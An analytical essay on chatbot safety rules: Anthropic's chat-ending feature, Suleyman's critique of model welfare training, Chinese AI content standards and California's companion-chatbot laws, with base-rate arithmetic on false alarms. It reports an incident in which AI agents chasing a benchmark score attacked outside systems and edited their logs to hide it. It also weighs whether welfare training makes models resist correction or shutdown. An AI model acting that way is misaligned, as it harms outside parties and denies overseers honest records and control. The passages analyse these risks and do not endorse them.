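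Anthropic can enforce its rule against "needless" cruelty, even if "excessive sycophancy" is too vague a standard for the California bills that trade groups opposed, because it wrote the rule, interprets it, and can ignore borderline cases. A company subject to AB 1064 would have had to follow a court's interpretation and would have been liable for its mistakes. The cruelty rule shows that a company will voluntarily work with a vague standard, but not that it could safely accept legal liability for one.

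### How often it triggers or misfires

Anthropic's announcement of the feature gives no figures for how often Claude closes a chat or how often it does so wrongly. Anthropic predicted at launch only that "the vast majority of users" would never notice the feature. That could be true even if half of the closures were mistakes, as long as there were few closures.

When the feature was new, a reporter for the technology site The Decoder tried to get Claude to end a conversation. *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the model "just kept chatting and refused to hang up". One attempt isn't enough to tell whether the threshold is properly high or the feature hardly works.

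Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. This shows that the company can remove accounts on a very large scale, but the bans came before the cruelty rule, so they are not evidence of how Anthropic enforces it.

We could settle most of the technical question if we knew the share of conversations that Claude closes, the share of those closures a human reviewer would call mistakes, and the number of closures in which the user turned out to be at risk. Anthropic is well placed to collect the first two figures. The third is harder to collect because a user whose conversation was closed may not come back.

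### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, thinks Anthropic is making a dangerous mistake. He mainly criticizes Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train the model. It describes Claude's moral status as "deeply uncertain" and is addressed largely to Claude.

In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) argues that developers shouldn't train AI models on the idea that they may be conscious and may be owed care. He says Anthropic trains Claude on a text that presents this idea, and that a model trained this way will come to act as though it's entitled to freedoms and protections. In his view, controlling an AI more capable than humanity would be extremely hard in any case, and controlling one that believes it has rights "may well be impossible".

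Suleyman supports this with three criticisms of Anthropic's approach:

- The reasoning is circular. Anthropic teaches Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, and people then take that uncertainty as a sign that it may have one.
- The constitution encourages human-like traits, including curiosity about its own existence and a clear sense of its values, so Claude naturally gives the impression of having a self to protect.
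- Consciousness probably depends on biology. It seems to have evolved to keep living things alive, and a language model has no body to keep stable.

The first criticism is strong. If a company trains a model to talk about itself in a certain way, what the model then says about itself is poor evidence of anything else. The criticism applies less directly to the 2025 feature, because Anthropic studied Opus 4 before it published this constitution and looked at the model's behaviour as well as its statements, though earlier training could have shaped both.

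The third is less certain than Suleyman's opening statement that "AIs are not conscious". He concedes in the essay that the science isn't settled and says consciousness "may" arise only in living systems. If he is right about biology, closing abusive chats is pointless, but that wouldn't make it dangerous. The danger comes entirely from the beliefs about itself that the model learns to hold, or at least to act on.

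Suleyman gives the example of an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told to maximise their score on a benchmark, coordinated an attack on outside systems and edited their logs to hide it. He asks readers to "imagine if they also believed they had feelings and rights". The incident is alarming, and it's good evidence that capable models can be hard to control. But the agents were pursuing a test score, so it's hardly any evidence about whether believing in their own rights would make them worse.

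Suleyman has continued to make this argument. In a November essay reported in 虎嗅's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), he demanded that anyone with evidence that an AI is conscious enough to deserve welfare make it public immediately. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covers a later interview on the Forward Future podcast.

Suleyman calls it "impossible" to control the resulting AI, not to build the protections. His warning makes sense only if Anthropic can train these ideas into a model quite effectively.

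### Whether the objection reaches measures outside training

The argument about control applies most clearly to the constitution and least clearly to the cruelty ban. A rule in a user policy changes what people may do, and Anthropic could enforce it with a filter and account limits, without telling the model about the rule.

A later model might learn about the policy anyway, since its training text will presumably include the policy and news stories about it. But that text will also include Suleyman's essay, and a worried developer could remove both the essay and the material about the policy.

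The conversation-ending feature falls somewhere in between. Claude has to know that it can end a chat and when it may do so, and a model that learns to end chats with some users has learned a little of what worries Suleyman. But Claude can only close one chat, which the user can reopen from an earlier message, and Anthropic can switch the feature off. A separate filter that closed abusive chats would spare the model just as much abuse if it were equally accurate, without teaching the model to end chats itself.

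Suleyman would probably reject that version too. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026), he objects to the training choice, but he also says that Microsoft wouldn't adopt comparable welfare measures. The September essay criticises Anthropic for giving its retired model Opus 3 an exit interview and a blog, neither of which is a training method. The worry there is that if companies treat models as though they had feelings, the public may start to believe they do and demand rights for them. That is a reasonable social concern, but it needs a different argument from the one about control.

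Anthropic published its reasons before Suleyman's essay appeared, but they supply most of a reply to it. The constitution, as Suleyman quotes it, calls the question of Claude's moral status "live enough to warrant caution". A reader can accept this without believing that Claude is conscious. A small chance of preventing real suffering can justify a measure that has almost no drawbacks.

Suleyman would answer that the downside is significant, because it includes a higher risk of losing control. He may be right about the constitution. It also says Claude should generally put safety first, including by not undermining human oversight, but whether that instruction outweighs the passages about welfare depends on how training generalises. A developer could investigate this by training two copies of a model, one with the welfare passages and one without, and comparing how often each resists correction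 or shutdown.

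## How much failure a feasible restriction may have

Anthropic can decide for itself how often Claude may wrongly close a chat. But when a legislature requires a restriction, someone has to decide how many failures break the law, and much of the dispute over whether protective rules are feasible depends on that number.

A law can require that a chatbot never produce the forbidden kind of reply, that it do so in no more than a stated share of test cases, or that the company take reasonable measures to prevent such replies. These standards differ in what they regulate as well as in strictness, so a company that built no safeguards could meet the first by luck and still violate the third.

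AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, came close to the first standard by requiring that a chatbot be "not foreseeably capable" of the listed harms. One of the bill's findings was that safety measures work less well in long conversations, according to AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws. A company would therefore have struggled to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen a failure in a long conversation.

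### What China demands of its own censorship

The test Chinese regulators use for political content allows some failure. Its thresholds appear in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. A company draws at least 300 questions from a bank that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company draws at least 300 more from a bank that the model should answer, and the model may refuse at most 5% of those. With samples of 300, a model can make 15 mistakes on each set and still pass.

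The second bank must have at least 20 questions on each of several subjects, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". So a company can't pass with a model that refuses every question that mentions the state, though it can choose uncontroversial questions about those subjects.

The national standard that followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps both figures, but in an appendix labelled "for reference". Its main text requires that at least 90% of sampled output be free of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. Under the appendix, an assessor must still mark a model as non-compliant if it misses any of these figures. CSET, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given the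 fierce competition among Chinese companies.

The figures are therefore sound, and show that the Chinese state accepts some measured failure even for the content it most wants to suppress. It also tolerates some forbidden material in the training data, since a manual check passes if 96% of the sampled items are clean.

This tolerance applies only to the test. Article 4 of the Interim Measures sets no acceptable failure rate, and regulators can still act against a company whose model passed and then gave a forbidden answer. The national standard also requires companies to monitor their services and fix the problems they find.

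The test is also easier to pass than the 95% threshold suggests. Under the 2024 document, a company could run the assessment itself, as long as people in three positions of responsibility signed the report. A model that refuses 93% of such questions overall would still pass by chance on about one in ten random samples of 300, and a company that fails can adjust the model and try again.

Companies may not be able to use a filter to pass the test, which would make it harder than it sounds. Both documents define model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing. If assessors apply that definition to refusals, a company would have to reach 95% through post-training, without a filter. Adding one would still keep users from seeing some of the failures.

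The test hardly covers the harms that protective rules are meant to prevent. The bank of questions the model should refuse has to cover only 17 of the 31 risks: the political and public-order bans and nine kinds of discrimination. Danger to a person's physical or mental health isn't among the 17, so a company could pass the 95% test without asking its model anything about suicide.

The separate bank of at least 2,000 questions that assessors use for the 90% mark does cover health, but only 20 of its questions have to be about it. A random sample of 1,000 would then include about ten health questions, and a model that failed all ten would lose one percentage point.

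Chinese censorship is therefore evidence that a protective law is feasible if it tolerates about one failure in 20 on a test, but not that a law tolerating no failures is feasible.

### What the protective laws demand

Newsom approved California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The law mainly requires companion chatbot operators to follow certain procedures, and it sets no maximum number of failures. Operators must maintain and publish a suicide protocol, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For known minors, they must also give break reminders every three hours and take "reasonable measures" against sexual content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that operators must start reporting annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027. A person injured by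 a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

California's companion-chatbot law closely follows SB 3008, which New York had already passed in 2025, as Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) point out in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*.

Newsom signed SB 1119, "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Legislators lowered its standard before passing it. One version required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor, according to the bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026), but the final law contains no such duty. The Assembly committee's summary of the June draft described a crisis protocol to reduce "any risk" that the chatbot would promote suicide. In the final text, published by GovBuddy, this became "any material risk".

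The law now requires operators to assess the risks to children before launch, take measures that "reasonably mitigate" them, and keep records of both. It also requires "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of conduct. Some involve particular topics, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Others are ways of relating to a child, such as simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

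SB 1119 is much stricter about settings. By default, a child's account must have push notifications switched off, a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, and no memory of past conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these defaults. A law can reasonably demand near-perfect compliance with these rules, because enforcing them doesn't require interpreting what the child means.

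Switching off memory could have stopped a chatbot from connecting a teenager's remarks over six weeks, but the law doesn't count information needed for the child's safety as memory. A company can therefore keep the notes that help it recognise a crisis but give up the memory that makes the chatbot feel like a friend.

An independent auditor must examine each operator by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. The auditor describes the safeguards and the tests of how well they work, and certifies the results under penalty of perjury. But the law sets no pass mark, so an operator could follow all its own policies and still have a safeguard that fails often. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue don't need an audit until 2032. This largely answers the startups' complaint about cost, but probably leaves many specialised companion apps unaudited until then.

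SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the measures against sexual content. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and SB 1119 sets no later date for that deletion. If the usual date applies, the old duties end six months before their replacements begin.

China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. In cases of suicide or self-harm, they required services to give set replies, hand over to a human operator and reach a guardian or emergency contact, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, as Just Security reports, and it took effect on 15 July.

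The final rules regulate both results and process. They ban content that encourages suicide or self-harm, as well as content that distorts a user's real relationships by inducing emotional dependency (China Daily, 2026). They also require platforms to detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis (Xinhua, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the rules add to the existing framework, so companies must still comply with the Interim Measures.

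Read literally, neither the ban on encouraging suicide nor the ban on inciting subversion allows any failures. Companies can operate under the subversion ban because regulators set a pass mark for filing and use their discretion afterwards. It is too early to know whether regulators will treat the suicide ban the same way.

| Rule | What it mainly requires | How others check it |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI standard, in force since November 2025 | A result, measured on a test | Assessment before filing |
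| China's human-like AI rules, in force since July 2026 | A result for banned content and a process for crises | Regulators |
| SB 243, signed October 2025 | A process and reasonable measures | Annual reports and lawsuits |
| SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | A process, reasonable measures and some fixed settings | Audits and lawsuits |
| AB 1064, vetoed October 2025 | A result, with no stated tolerance for failure | Lawsuits |

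Fraser and colleagues would add a general duty of care that covers harms nobody listed in advance. They argue that current rules focus on particular harms and procedures and miss the power companies gain over users who are attached to a chatbot. Such a duty might deal better with dependence, which no list of forbidden sentences can describe. But developers would know even less beforehand about what counts as failure, and this vagueness is what the trade groups complained about. California moved away from a general duty when it dropped the "unreasonable risk" provision.

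### A 95% pass mark and rare distress

None of these protective laws sets a numerical limit on mistakes. China's 5% limit is too loose for censorship in everyday use, and an example with invented figures shows that it would also be too loose if a legislator borrowed it to cover rare distress.

Suppose that 1,500 of every 1,000,000 conversations (0.15%) involve a user at serious risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The share of conversations is probably lower than the share of users, because most users have several conversations a week, and a lower share would make the results below worse.

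Now suppose a restriction performs exactly at the Chinese pass marks. It catches 95% of the risky conversations and misfires on 5% of the other 998,500:

- It catches 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425 risky conversations.
- It misses 75.
- It interrupts 0.05 × 998,500 = 49,925 conversations that involve no serious risk.

The share of its interventions that are warranted is

1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 49,925) = 2.8%,

or about one in 36.

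On the test bank, the same restriction refuses 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse and 15 of the 300 it should answer, so 95% of its refusals are correct. This share is higher than in real use because the bank contains equal numbers of both kinds of question, while in real use there are 666 ordinary conversations for every risky one.

At least half of the interventions would be warranted only if the restriction misfired on no more than about 0.14% of ordinary conversations. A sample of 300 conversations is far too small to check that. A restriction that misfired at that rate would make 0.4 mistakes in the sample on average, and one that misfired three times as often would make 1.3, so a tester could hardly tell them apart.

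Such a low rate may be possible. Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of real queries. If a restriction had false alarms at that rate and still caught 1,425 risky conversations, it would misfire on 499 others, and 74% of its interventions would be warranted. But requests for help with a chemical weapon are usually much easier to recognise than signs of despair.

The test questions may also be too easy. China's standard requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, but signs of distress are often subtle. The choice of questions therefore largely determines which models pass. If a 95% pass mark applied to appropriate responses, DeepSeek's R1 would pass a test made up of explicit statements of suicidal thinking and fail badly on one made up of hints.

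The 75 missed conversations would probably come disproportionately from users who hint, joke or change the subject, and perhaps nobody else in these users' lives has noticed.

### How graded responses change the cost

Whether 49,925 false alarms are tolerable depends on what the chatbot does when it raises one. Let *B* be the average benefit of a warranted intervention and *C* the average harm of an unwarranted one. The restriction does more good than harm if

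1,425 × *B* > 49,925 × *C*,

which means that *B* has to be more than 35 times *C*.

A kind question about how the user is feeling could easily pass that test, because most people who didn't need it would lose a few seconds, and someone who did might start talking. Locking an account or calling a parent might not pass. For example, a false alarm that led to a call home could badly hurt a teenager who has told only the chatbot about being gay.

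A company can therefore use a sensitive check for mild responses and a stricter one for severe responses. Suppose the chatbot asks its question in all 51,350 flagged conversations, and a second check of the users' answers flags 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms. That leaves about 1,283 real cases and 999 false alarms, so 56% of the severe responses are warranted. *B* now needs to be only about 0.8 times *C*.

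The second check also reduces the staff time needed for human help. If staff spent ten minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need about 8,600 hours for every million conversations with the first check alone, and about 380 hours with both checks.

However, the second check wrongly dismisses about 142 of the 1,425 people at risk, who get only the question. In practice, the two checks would probably share some mistakes, so the real figures would be worse. Mild responses can also do some harm, because someone who has 20 ordinary conversations a month would get one mistaken question a month on average and may learn to ignore it.

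SB 1119 requires graded responses of this kind. An operator's crisis protocol has to include a clear referral to a service such as a hotline. The operator must go further only if it finds a "credible and imminent threat", either by notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's or by giving the child a quick way to connect to a helpline. It shouldn't notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child. The June draft would have required operators to notify parents by default within 12 hours of signs of a "substantial risk" of any covered harm. That lower threshold would have caught more children in danger, but it would also have produced many more false alarms to parents, the most damaging kind.

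A blunt refusal can't be graded like this, which is a disadvantage of copying the Chinese approach. A test that records only whether the model refused would count a kind question as a failure and a locked account as a success. A useful pass mark for distress would need a separate error limit for each response, generous for mistaken questions and very strict for mistaken calls to parents.

### The four objections under each standard

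The trade groups' objections fare very differently under the three standards:

- The claim that no developer can guarantee an output never occurs survives only against a law that demands perfection.
- The claim that the harms are too vague is strongest against a demand for perfection, mostly disappears under a test whose questions show what counts (provided that trained judges agree on the answers), and partly survives under reasonable measures because a court may decide only afterwards what was reasonable.
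- The claim that a safe restriction would block useful speech is very strong if a single failure breaks the law, becomes a measurable error rate under a test, and survives under reasonable measures only to the extent that fear of lawsuits makes companies overcautious.
- The claim that services can't know who is a child would defeat a law that required perfect age checks, but a test can allow for errors, SB 1119 doesn't require perfect checks, and even AB 1064 would have asked only whether the operator had "reasonably determined" that the user was not a child.
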